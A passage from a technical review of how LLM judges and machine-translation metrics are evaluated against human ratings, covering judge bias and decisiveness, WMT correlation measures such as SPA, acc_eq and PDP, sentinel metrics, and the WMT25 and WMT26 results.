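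RewardBench, the item-level benchmark that failed to predict these results, tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. Developers of reward models try to do well on it, so some models may fit it unusually closely. But Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also found that a judge's accuracy on single answers does not always match its ability to rank systems.

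Gera and colleagues looked for system-dependent bias by comparing each system's win rates against every opponent, as scored by the judge, with those from human judgments. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Combining several judges would not remove a bias that most of them share.

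Llama 3 70B favoured its own answers with three of the four prompts, by 9 to 15 percentage points in win rate, but most of the other judges showed no clear self-preference.

The judges also differed in what Gera and colleagues call *decisiveness*, the tendency to exaggerate win rates. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. The researchers measured this by fitting a curve with one parameter, α, to each judge's win rates. An α of 1 means no exaggeration, while an α of 4 turns a human win rate of 60% into 71% and one of 80% into 97%.

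| Judge | Decisiveness (α) | Spread of bias across systems | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, score from 0 to 100 | 4.09 | 0.079 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five labels | 3.90 | 0.120 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "yes" | 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 1.17 | 0.123 | 0.37 |

The spread of bias is the standard deviation of a judge's bias across systems, after removing the effect of decisiveness. The first two judges in the table are about equally decisive, but the one with more uneven bias ranks the systems worse. Across all 48 judges, tau correlated at −0.56 with the spread of bias and at 0.55 with decisiveness. The two traits were almost unrelated, so together they account for a little under 60% of the variation in tau.

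A decisive judge exaggerates the gaps between systems but keeps their direction, whereas a lenient judge makes the gaps too small. A judge's average squared error in win rates therefore had almost no correlation (−0.19) with how well it ranked the systems, as measured by tau, while the share of pairs in which it picked the right winner had a correlation of 0.96 with tau. Decisive judges may rank better because their scores contain less of the noise that pulls win rates towards 50%. The human win rates may also be too close to 50%, because they combine the votes of many people with different tastes.

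The human votes and the judges' scores came from different prompts and answers, although the 500 instructions were meant to match the kinds of question people ask on Chatbot Arena. Athene-70B may really have done better on those instructions, which would explain some of the apparent bias towards it.

### Averages that are still noisy

Averaging must also reduce the noise in the human ratings. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared people's ratings with those of a panel of three language-model judges on five traits, such as how cautious or wordy a model is. The judges rated 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

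People agreed only modestly about single answers, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. If those figures are the reliability of one person's ratings, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with those ratings is only 0.42 to 0.66. When ratings were averaged by model, the correlations between people and judges ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. The last column of the table divides these correlations by the square root of the human averages' reliability to allow for the remaining noise.

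| Trait | Correlation between people and judges across models | Reliability of the human averages | Correlation after allowing for human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The human averages came from a median of 37 ratings per model, too few to measure the differences between models reliably. So the judges probably agree with people about the models more closely than the uncorrected figures suggest, except perhaps on deference. With 25 models, all of these correlations are imprecise.

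The same noise affects the study's evidence of bias. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the length of a model's answers, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. Contreras takes this as a sign that the judges rely too much on length, which would be a system-dependent bias against models that write long answers when brevity is valued. But noise in the human averages lowers their correlation with length. The same correction raises 0.44 to 0.79, close to the judges' 0.87.

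The results for responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, are harder to explain this way. The models' descriptions of themselves in a questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Correcting for noise raises the human figure only to about 0.26. The judges may be rewarding something that people do not, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. Agreement among the three judges would not rule this out, because all three could share the preference.

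## How has machine translation research tested its metrics?

Machine translation researchers call an automated judge a *metric*. Since at least 2008, the organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, have collected human ratings of translations from competing systems and checked which metrics best predict those ratings. Each translation is usually one *segment*, a sentence until 2024 and a longer passage since.

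Earlier metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Later ones such as BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the two by meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of words. COMET uses a language model trained on human ratings from earlier years. Many recent metrics work by prompting a large language model.

The organisers have also repeatedly changed how they decide which metric is best. Each new measure fixed a fault in an earlier one, but most introduced a new one.

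### The human scores

The table shows the kinds of human score that WMT (2026) lists for its metrics tasks.

| Human score | Years | What raters do |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | 2008–2015 | Put several translations in order |
| Direct assessment | 2016–2022 | Score each translation from 0 to 100 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | 2020–2024 | Mark every error and its severity |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | 2025 | Mark the errors, then score the translation from 0 to 100 |
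| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | Do the same with several translations on one screen |

Freitag's professional translators used MQM, deducting one point for most minor errors and five for most major ones. A perfect translation scores 0, and one with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

In ESA, the rater again assigns the final score, but some points on the scale have fixed meanings. In 2025, 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which allows only steps of 5 and ties scores to how much work a translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

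### A bad system can make a bad metric look good

For years, the usual system-level test was Pearson's r between systems' average human scores and average metric scores. In 2020, Nitika Mathur and colleagues showed that this correlation is highly sensitive to outlier systems (recounted in Shayegh and Kazemi, *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, 2026). A few systems that are much worse than the rest can produce a high r on their own.

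Suppose two metrics score four good translation systems and one very bad one. The first metric gives the bad system a much lower score than the rest but ranks the good ones in reverse order. The second ranks all five correctly but scores the bad system only slightly below the others.

| System | People | Metric that only spots the bad system | Metric that ranks all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
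| 2 | 80 | 86 | 55 |
| 3 | 82 | 84 | 60 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 65 |
| 5 | 86 | 80 | 70 |
| Pearson's r | | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Pearson's r without system 1 | | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The metric that only distinguishes the bad system from the rest has a much higher Pearson's r than the other metric. But people can identify a system that bad without a metric. Developers mostly compare systems of similar quality, such as last month's version and this month's, and this metric would get every one of those comparisons wrong.

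Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy in 2021. It is the share of system pairs that the metric and human raters put in the same order. Without ties, this is Kendall's tau on a different scale, (1 + τ)/2, so a metric that orders systems at random scores about 0.5. An outlier system affects only the pairs that include it, however bad it is. WMT used the measure from 2021 to 2023.

### Comparing degrees of confidence

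Pairwise accuracy gives every pair of systems equal weight. If two systems are almost equally good, their order in the human scores may depend on which segments the raters happened to see. But a metric that reverses that order loses as much accuracy as one that ranks a terrible system above an excellent one.

Brian Thompson and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which compares how sure the metric and the people are. For each pair of systems, a permutation test swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and recalculates the gap between their averages. WMT repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system leads by at least as much as it really did. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means that the scores give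 no reason to prefer either. With p_h from the human scores and p_m from the metric's,

SPA = 1 − average of |p_h − p_m| over all pairs

For example, the human p-value for a pair of systems might be 0.40, a very slight preference for the first system. One metric might give a p-value of 0.55, slightly in favour of the second system, and another might give 0.01, strongly in favour of the first.

| | Metric that leans slightly the wrong way | Metric that is sure of the right answer |
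|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| SPA | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Pairwise accuracy scores the second metric higher, while SPA scores the first higher. SPA's ranking makes sense if the human scores contain all the available evidence. But if there were few raters and the second metric detected a real difference that they missed, SPA would penalise it for being more precise than they were.

SPA also distinguishes between metrics more finely than pairwise accuracy does. Five systems form only ten pairs, so pairwise accuracy can change only in steps of 0.1. In the WMT25 results, SPA sorted the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

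The lenient judge in the running example has a pairwise accuracy of 1 because it ranks systems A, B, C and D perfectly. Suppose people and the judge both assess 200 answers from each system, with different questions for each system, and the observed pass rates match the long-run ones. For A and B, the human p-value in favour of B is 0.02, while the judge's is 0.17 because the judge shrinks the gap between the two systems. Over all six pairs, SPA is 0.93. With 850 answers per system, it rises to 0.99 because the judge's smaller gaps then become clear too. SPA is therefore lower when the judge needs more data than people do to separate the systems, but it can't show that the judge passes 79% of system A's answers when people would pass half.

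### Three ways to group segment scores

At segment level there is a further choice, because the scores form a grid with a row for each source text and a column for each system. A statistic can use the whole grid at once, or compare scores only within a row or only within a column and then average the results. Suppose two systems translate an easy text and a hard one:

| | People, system 1 | People, system 2 | Metric, system 1 | Metric, system 2 |
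|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text | 90 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Hard text | 50 | 40 | 40 | 45 |

Pearson's r is 0.93 over the whole grid (researchers call this the *global* correlation), 1.00 within each system and −1.00 within each text. The metric correctly gives the hard text's translations lower scores, but for both texts it gives the worse translation the higher score.

The global correlation indicates whether a higher score means a better translation regardless of the text and the system, which matters to someone who applies one pass mark to everything. The correlation grouped by system indicates whether the metric can identify a given system's weakest translations, for example to send them to a human editor. The correlation grouped by text indicates whether the metric can identify the best of several translations of the same text.

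WMT's recent segment-level measures group translations by source text, partly because a metric can get a good global correlation by identifying difficult texts, without assessing the translations at all. But each group is small, often with fewer than 30 translations. If all but one are perfect and the other has one trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier in its group, and Pearson's r for that text depends entirely on whether the metric detects the error.

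### Giving credit for ties

Good translations often deserve the same score. If two translations of a sentence have no errors, both score 0 under MQM. Older versions of Kendall's tau gave metrics no credit for scoring such translations equally. Some statistics, including Pearson's r and tau-b, are undefined for a text if its translations all receive the same score.

Daniel Deutsch and colleagues proposed a segment-level accuracy in 2023 that treats a tie as a prediction like any other. If C is the number of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, and T is the number that both call a tie,

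acc_eq = (C + T) / all pairs

Many metrics give scores to several decimal places, so they rarely produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added *tie calibration*, which counts two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. For each metric, they choose the ε that maximizes its accuracy on the test data, which somewhat inflates that accuracy.

In the next example, people give MQM scores to three translations of each of two texts. One metric makes fine distinctions everywhere, and the other gives the same score to every translation without a serious error.

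| | People | Fine-grained metric | Coarse metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 95, 85, 75 | 95, 95, 95 |
| Text 2 | 0, −1, −10 | 95, 90, 70 | 95, 95, 70 |
| Kendall's tau-a | | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| acc_eq after tie calibration | | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The fine-grained metric ranks all three ordered pairs correctly, so it has the higher tau-a. However, it gives very different scores to three perfect translations. An ε of 10 turns two of the three pairs of perfect translations into ties, but it also wrongly ties the first two translations of text 2, which differ slightly. The coarse metric's only error is that same tie, so it has the higher acc_eq.

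### Metrics that can't see what they are judging

In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues devised a way to test the methods used to rank machine translation metrics. They built *sentinel metrics*, which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One, sentinel-src, uses only the source text. Another, sentinel-cand, uses only the translation, so it can't check whether the meaning matches the source. If a method ranks a sentinel highly, it is probably rewarding something other than good judgment.

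Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, calculated four segment-level measures for 26 metrics on English-to-German translations from WMT24. The table gives some of their results, with each metric's rank in brackets. They proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson themselves.

| Metric | Pearson within each text | Global Pearson | acc_eq | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
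| XCOMET | 0.404 (2) | 0.459 (1) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.381 (4) | 0.311 (9) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| sentinel-cand | 0.298 (11) | 0.306 (10) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| BLEU | 0.196 (22) | 0.149 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| sentinel-src | 0.000 (25) | 0.262 (13) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

The metric sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, yet it ranks 13th by global Pearson correlation, ahead of BLEU. This confirms that a metric can achieve a respectable global correlation just by predicting which texts are difficult.

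Under acc_eq, sentinel-src ranks last, as it should, with a score of 0.429. It ties every pair, so it is right only when people also give a tie, and about 43% of the human pairs must therefore have been ties. BLEU scores only slightly higher, at 0.431, probably because tie calibration set its threshold so wide that nearly every pair counted as a tie.

Sentinel-cand's sixth place under acc_eq is more troubling, because it puts the metric ahead of COMET-22, which uses the source, the translation and a reference. Some of this success may be legitimate, since a system that produces awkward German may also misinterpret the English. But a metric that can't detect a fluent mistranslation should not outrank most other metrics.

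### Restoring the size of differences

Dilanni and Deutsch trace sentinel-cand's high rank to the way acc_eq counts pairs. It ignores how far apart two translations are, so a metric that notices many trivial flaws can do better than one that notices the few serious errors. Their measure, *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), compares the sizes of the gaps. For every text and every pair of systems, let Δh be the difference between the two human scores and Δm the difference between the two metric scores. Then

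PDP = ΣΔh·Δm / √(ΣΔh² · ΣΔm²)

The sums in PDP include every pair of translations of the same text, pooled across all texts. If every text has the same number of translations, this is the same as subtracting each text's average from its scores and then calculating one global Pearson correlation. PDP therefore compares only translations of the same text, without calculating a separate correlation for each small group.

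The next table has four translations of one text. One metric ranks the small errors correctly but barely penalizes a severe one. The other penalizes the severe error but puts the small ones in the wrong order.

| Translation | People | Metric that orders small errors | Metric that spots the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | −1 | 80 | 82 |
| 3 | −2 | 70 | 84 |
| 4 | −25 | 75 | 10 |
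| acc_eq | | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| PDP | | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The same arithmetic made Pearson's r misleading for five systems, where one very bad system hid the metric's failure to rank the others. Whether this effect is a fault or an advantage depends only on the purpose. Here, PDP gives the higher score to the metric that detects the very bad translation, which is easy to defend because a reader suffers far more from translation 4 than from choosing translation 2 over translation 1.

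To check their explanation, Dilanni and Deutsch constructed a perfect detector for each category of error in the MQM data and scored each detector as if it were a metric. The detectors' scores under PDP followed the average seriousness of the errors more closely (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for acc_eq), while their scores under acc_eq followed the number of errors more closely (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP). Both measures tracked each category's total contribution to the human scores about equally well, at 0.88 for PDP and 0.90 for acc_eq. So neither measure is simply wrong, but they differ in how they weigh many minor errors against fewer serious ones.

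A second check treated human ratings as metrics. WMT23 had three rounds of human ratings for English to German, and ratings from the second and third rounds should predict the first better than any program. PDP ranked them first and second, but acc_eq ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automated metrics. If human raters do predict one another better than programs do, this is good evidence against acc_eq.

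Dilanni and Deutsch also added artificial errors to the human scores and measured how quickly each statistic fell. PDP and global Pearson withstood random noise best and were less affected by a bias towards one system, but they were the most vulnerable to a single extreme score. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this vulnerability less serious, because people can find and cap extreme scores but can't remove noise. They argue that system-level measures should detect a bias towards one system. Because PDP is less sensitive to such a bias, a good PDP alone is no evidence that a metric treats systems fairly.

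### WMT25: different winners for systems and segments

In 2025 the organisers used SPA for systems and acc_eq, grouped by text, for segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs with around 20 translation systems each. The table shows averages over the 14 pairs that had reference translations. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and includes the reference translation in the prompt.

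| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level (acc_eq) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models did best at system level, but three much simpler metrics took the top places at segment level. GPT-4.1, which did best of all at system level, scored below BLEU at segment level and slightly below sentinel-cand, a metric that does not use the source text.

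Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs further analysis. They suggest that several differences from earlier years may have contributed: the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, the segments were longer and so fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more.

Ties are another likely cause. Sentinel-src's score suggests that raters tied at most about a fifth of the pairs in 2025, far below the 43% for English to German in 2024. Long passages seldom have identical faults, and a scale from 0 to 100 lets raters score them differently. With so few ties, a metric that ordered the pairs at random and never gave a tie would score at least 0.40. Eleven of the 12 language models that the organisers prompted, including Claude 4, scored lower.

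Claude 4 scored worse than a coin toss at ordering single translations but ranked systems better than almost every other metric, probably because it gave many translations the same round number, such as 85. Every tie that people did not share then counted as an error, and tie calibration couldn't help, because it can create ties but not break them. Averaging over many segments removes the problem at system level. If so, the segment-level results mainly show that these models gave coarse scores, not that chrF measures translation quality better.

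The calculation may also contain an error, because Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, below sentinel-src's 0.193. Any metric can match sentinel-src's score by tying everything, so calibration should not leave a metric with a lower one.

### The organisers' further checks

Lavie and colleagues first tested whether using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) had changed the system-level results by recalculating them with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The scores barely changed. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on both measures, and the largest change for any metric was 0.033. SPA distinguished more finely between metrics, but its use did not explain why the older metrics had done so well.

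Next they removed translation systems whose developers had probably used a metric in training, since that metric tends to score such systems higher than people do. COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and several related metrics improved by similar amounts. GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. Part of COMET-22's poor result in the main table therefore came from the systems being scored. A metric's agreement with people can change after it is measured, depending on how developers use the metric.

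The quality of the references also mattered. In five language pairs, people ranked the human reference above every system. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), it ranked around the middle. The SPA of BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and similar metrics was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the pairs with mediocre references. In those pairs, the SPA of several language models that didn't use references was 0.11 to 0.20 higher, so the two groups must also differ in some other way. The pairs with mediocre references involve languages with a great deal of training text, which may make the models better at evaluating them. The comparison still supports the view that chrF and similar metrics need good references, but it can't show exactly how much a bad reference lowers their SPA.

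The last check tested how well the metrics detect complete failures, which Lavie and colleagues define as translations with a human score below 10. Some systems had translated into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or written Serbian in the wrong alphabet. For each metric, the organisers chose the threshold that best separated these failures from the other translations. They measured this separation by the F1 score, which is high only if the metric finds most of the failures and flags few other translations by mistake. They also tested a second human rater in the same way.

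| | Second human rater | Best metric | sentinel-src |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| English to Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| English to Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |

For Egyptian Arabic, many metrics scored 76%, the same as sentinel-src. Flagging every translation would achieve that score if about 61% of them were failures, so those metrics were no use for identifying failures. Claude 4 did barely better, at 77%. The metrics also benefited from thresholds chosen on the test data. They did not trail the second rater in every language. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 scored 54% and the second rater 46%.

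A good SPA gave no warning of these failures, because it depends only on each system's average.

### WMT26: language models lead on both levels

In 2026 WMT changed the human scores and the segment-level measure. Raters used contrastive ESA and saw three translations at a time. In its overview, WMT lists 21 language pairs and asks teams with limited resources to prioritize eight of them. References, where they existed, were machine translations that people had corrected or that had been selected automatically, rather than translations written from scratch.

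*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent on its translation models, reproduces ten rows from the organisers' findings paper, covering the eight priority pairs. At segment level, the organisers used a "screen-based" PDP, which apparently compares only translations that a rater saw together. They kept SPA at system level and ranked metrics by the average of the two measures.

| Metric | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) | Average |
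|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10, a combination of several metrics | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly, based on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
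| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The segment-level result of 2025 has reversed. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads chrF by 0.135, and BERTScore is near the bottom. This fits the suspicion that ties had lowered the language models' scores, because PDP does not count a tie as an error when people see a small difference. The reversal doesn't prove this, since the models, languages, references and rating method also changed. Recalculating the 2025 results with PDP would be a much better test.

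The lead at system level is far smaller, at 0.034. Even with a new and uncertain kind of reference translation, a program that counts shared letter sequences came close to the best language models at deciding which of two systems is better, though it was well behind them at judging single translations.

Tencent chose which ten rows to reproduce, and they are not a fair sample of the field. The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", but none of the ten rows shows a compact open model near the top. *Hy-MT3* uses the table to introduce Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, which runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and scores 0.744 for PDP and 0.920 for SPA. Its average of 0.832 is only 0.002 above that of Gemini 3.6 Flash without the rubric. That small difference is a weak reason to adopt TransRubric, although the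 rubric also makes the judge list the errors it finds, which may be useful.

*Hy-MT3* also compares TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 217 texts, each with three translations. On average, the annotators agreed with an expert-revised reference about which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time, even though the experts had built that reference from the annotators' own scores. TransRubric agreed 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. Choosing between good translations of the same text is evidently hard even for professionals, so a metric's modest segment-level score may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the metric.

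The report's other claim from this study, that TransRubric is more stable than people, is weaker. It is based on TransRubric's scores for a translation varying by 3.3 points over ten runs, while the ten annotators' scores varied by 15.6. But this compares repeated runs of one judge with the scores of ten different people. A fair comparison would have one annotator score the same translations ten times.

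### What the measures leave out

Like Pearson's r, the newer measures don't change if a metric adds 20 points to every score or halves every score. PDP restores only the relative size of differences, not how many points on the human scale a given metric difference corresponds to. Kocmi and colleagues studied that question separately in 2024.

WMT's tests of scores have therefore measured rank agreement and, with Pearson's r and PDP, proportional agreement on differences. They have not measured absolute agreement, even though the human scores now have a stated meaning. A metric could give 90 to every translation that needs substantial revision and 95 to every translation that needs none, and still do very well. The organisers had good reasons for this choice, since BLEU, COMET and a prompted language model produce numbers on unrelated scales, and a measure that required matching levels would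 mostly have favoured metrics that used the right units. Someone who needs a pass mark has to test it separately. WMT began to do this in 2026 with a task on finding error-free segments. For that task, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, show two metrics that separate good from bad translations about equally well but respond differently to a change of threshold.

Researchers also still disagree about how to measure rank agreement. The 2026 metrics task at IWSLT, a similar competition for spoken language, used SPA for systems but kept Kendall's tau-b for single segments. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) follows the same rules. A metric could do well in one competition and badly in the other with the same scores.

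After almost two decades of revisions, no coefficient has replaced all the others, because people use metrics for different things. The WMT26 results for chrF and COMET-22 are a small example. A team without the budget for a large language model should prefer chrF for choosing between two systems, since its SPA is 0.028 higher. For choosing between two translations of the same passage, COMET-22 is very slightly better, with a PDP 0.009 higher. The official average ranks chrF above COMET-22, so a team that wants to compare single translations would choose the slightly worse metric by following it.

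## What does a score gap say about close, strong or new systems?

WMT's tests measure how well a metric ranks systems, but people comparing two systems usually look at the gap between their scores. A metric can rank every system correctly and still produce gaps that mean little to people.

Suppose a judge reports pass rates of 60, 80, 88 and 90% for systems A, B, C and D. The order is right, but human pass rates would rise by 10 percentage points from each system to the next. The judge's scores put B 20 points above A and D only 2 points above C, so a developer would wrongly conclude that the step from A to B was ten times as large as the step from C to D.

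Ceiling effects often compress score gaps near the top of a scale. Other judges stretch the gaps, as the decisive judges in *JuStRank* did. The lenient judge shrinks every gap to 38% of its true size, so a gap twice as large means twice the gain. This holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system.

### How often people agree with a gap

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how large the gap between two systems' metric scores must be before people are likely to prefer the higher-scoring system. They used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems, covering 94 languages. For each gap size, they took the 300 pairs whose gaps were closest to it, counted how often people preferred the system with the higher metric score, and fitted a curve to the results. The table shows the gap in each metric that corresponds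 to a given level of agreement with people.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

When one system leads another by two BLEU points, people prefer the leader about 77% of the time. For a two-point lead, the figure is 90% with xCOMET and more than 95% with COMET-22.

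These percentages show how often people prefer the higher-scoring system, not how much better they think it is. Doubling a COMET-22 gap from 0.35 to 0.70 raises the chance of agreement from 70% to about 85%, but people may not see twice the improvement.

The estimates for very small gaps are less reliable because of the curve's formula:

agreement = φ₁ / (1 + e^(−φ₂ · gap))

Here φ₁ is the upper limit, and the formula always gives half of φ₁ when the score gap is zero. BLEU's limit is about 89%, so its curve starts at about 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. This low start comes from the formula rather than from any property of BLEU, and 50% would be a more sensible starting point.

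A significance test on a metric's scores shows only whether the metric would probably favour the same system on another sample of sentences. With enough sentences, even a tiny gap becomes significant. As Kocmi and colleagues added sentences to their comparisons of three pairs of WMT23 systems, the gap in COMETKiwi-22 scores stayed about the same while the p-value fell.

The same would happen with the lenient judge. If people would pass 80% of one system's answers and 81% of another's, the judge's pass rates would differ by 0.38 points. With 50,000 answers from each system, that gap would be about two standard errors, which is statistically significant, but few users would notice the difference. A judge's bias towards one system can also make a gap significant. Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting both the significance of a gap and the estimated agreement with people.

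The estimates also depend on which systems are being compared. People agreed with a two-point BLEU lead about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. A likely reason is that BLEU gives higher scores to translations worded like the reference. Two versions of one system tend to use similar wording, so this bias largely cancels out, but unrelated systems may word things very differently.

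Kocmi and colleagues therefore advised against ever using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. That advice may not hold for newer systems, since chrF did slightly better than COMET-22 at comparing systems in WMT26. The study by Kocmi and colleagues included no metrics that prompt a large language model, and almost none of its translation systems were language models. A team using a newer judge would need to repeat the method on its own data.

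### Equal errors, different scores

A metric can also use its scale differently from one language to another. *XQ-MEval* (2026) measures this with translations that contain a known number of errors. The researchers started with correct translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert serious errors, such as omissions and mistranslations. After native speakers removed the unsuitable errors, the researchers combined the rest to make translations with one to five errors each. Under MQM, each serious error lowers the score by five points in every language.

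| | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, German | 91.5 | 74.0 | 55.0 |
| xCOMET, Lao | 63.7 | 36.1 | 21.0 |
| xCOMET, Sinhala | 69.7 | 37.1 | 20.3 |
| COMET-22, German | 87.4 | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| COMET-22, Lao | 88.2 | 79.1 | 71.2 |
| COMET-22, Sinhala | 92.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 |

On average, xCOMET scored German translations with four errors higher (66.1) than Lao translations with one. The Lao errors may have been more serious, but that can't fully explain the gap, because COMET-22 gave German the lowest scores of the three languages.

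Developers of multilingual systems often average a metric's scores across languages. If every system translates into the same languages, a constant difference in level between languages doesn't affect the ranking, but a difference in how quickly scores fall as errors increase does. When the number of errors goes from one to five, COMET-22 scores fall by 23 points in German and only 13 in Sinhala, so the average gives more weight to errors in German.

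This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system makes one error per sentence in German and four in Sinhala. Its average COMET-22 score would be 85.1. A second system that makes three errors per sentence in German and one in Sinhala would average 84.1, despite making fewer errors in total.

The researchers propose normalizing the scores before averaging them, by subtracting each language's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They tested this on artificial systems with known numbers of errors in all nine languages. Across seven metrics, Kendall's tau with the true ranking was 0.83 to 0.90 without normalization and 0.86 to 0.93 with it. This modest improvement may be smaller on other data because the averages and standard deviations came from the same collection of translations as the test. On real translations into German and Spanish, normalization raised one metric's correlation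 with human rankings only from 0.45 to 0.47. Reporting each language separately avoids the problem but doesn't produce a single overall score.

### Close systems

A judge's correlation with people depends on how much the systems differ as well as on how accurate the judge is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the systems' human scores and ε the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If the errors are independent of the human scores, then

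r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

If the human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation is 0.90, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. The table shows what happens when the same judge, with errors of the same size, scores systems that are closer together. The last two columns assume normally distributed scores.

| Standard deviation of human scores | Correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
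|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.90 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 5 points | 0.72 | 0.51 | 24% |
| 2.5 points | 0.46 | 0.30 | 35% |

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A high correlation over a whole leaderboard may therefore not hold among the top systems, which are often close together. The outlier systems in WMT's data widened the range and so raised the correlation.

Gao and colleagues found that automatic rankings of language models became much less accurate when the models performed similarly. Kocmi and colleagues found that COMETKiwi-22 agreed with people on 84.3% of the system pairs from 2019 to 2021, but on only 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023. BLEU's agreement fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. Range restriction may explain part of these declines if the newer systems were closer in quality, but the texts had also become more varied and the rating method had changed.

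### The top of the ranking in retrieval

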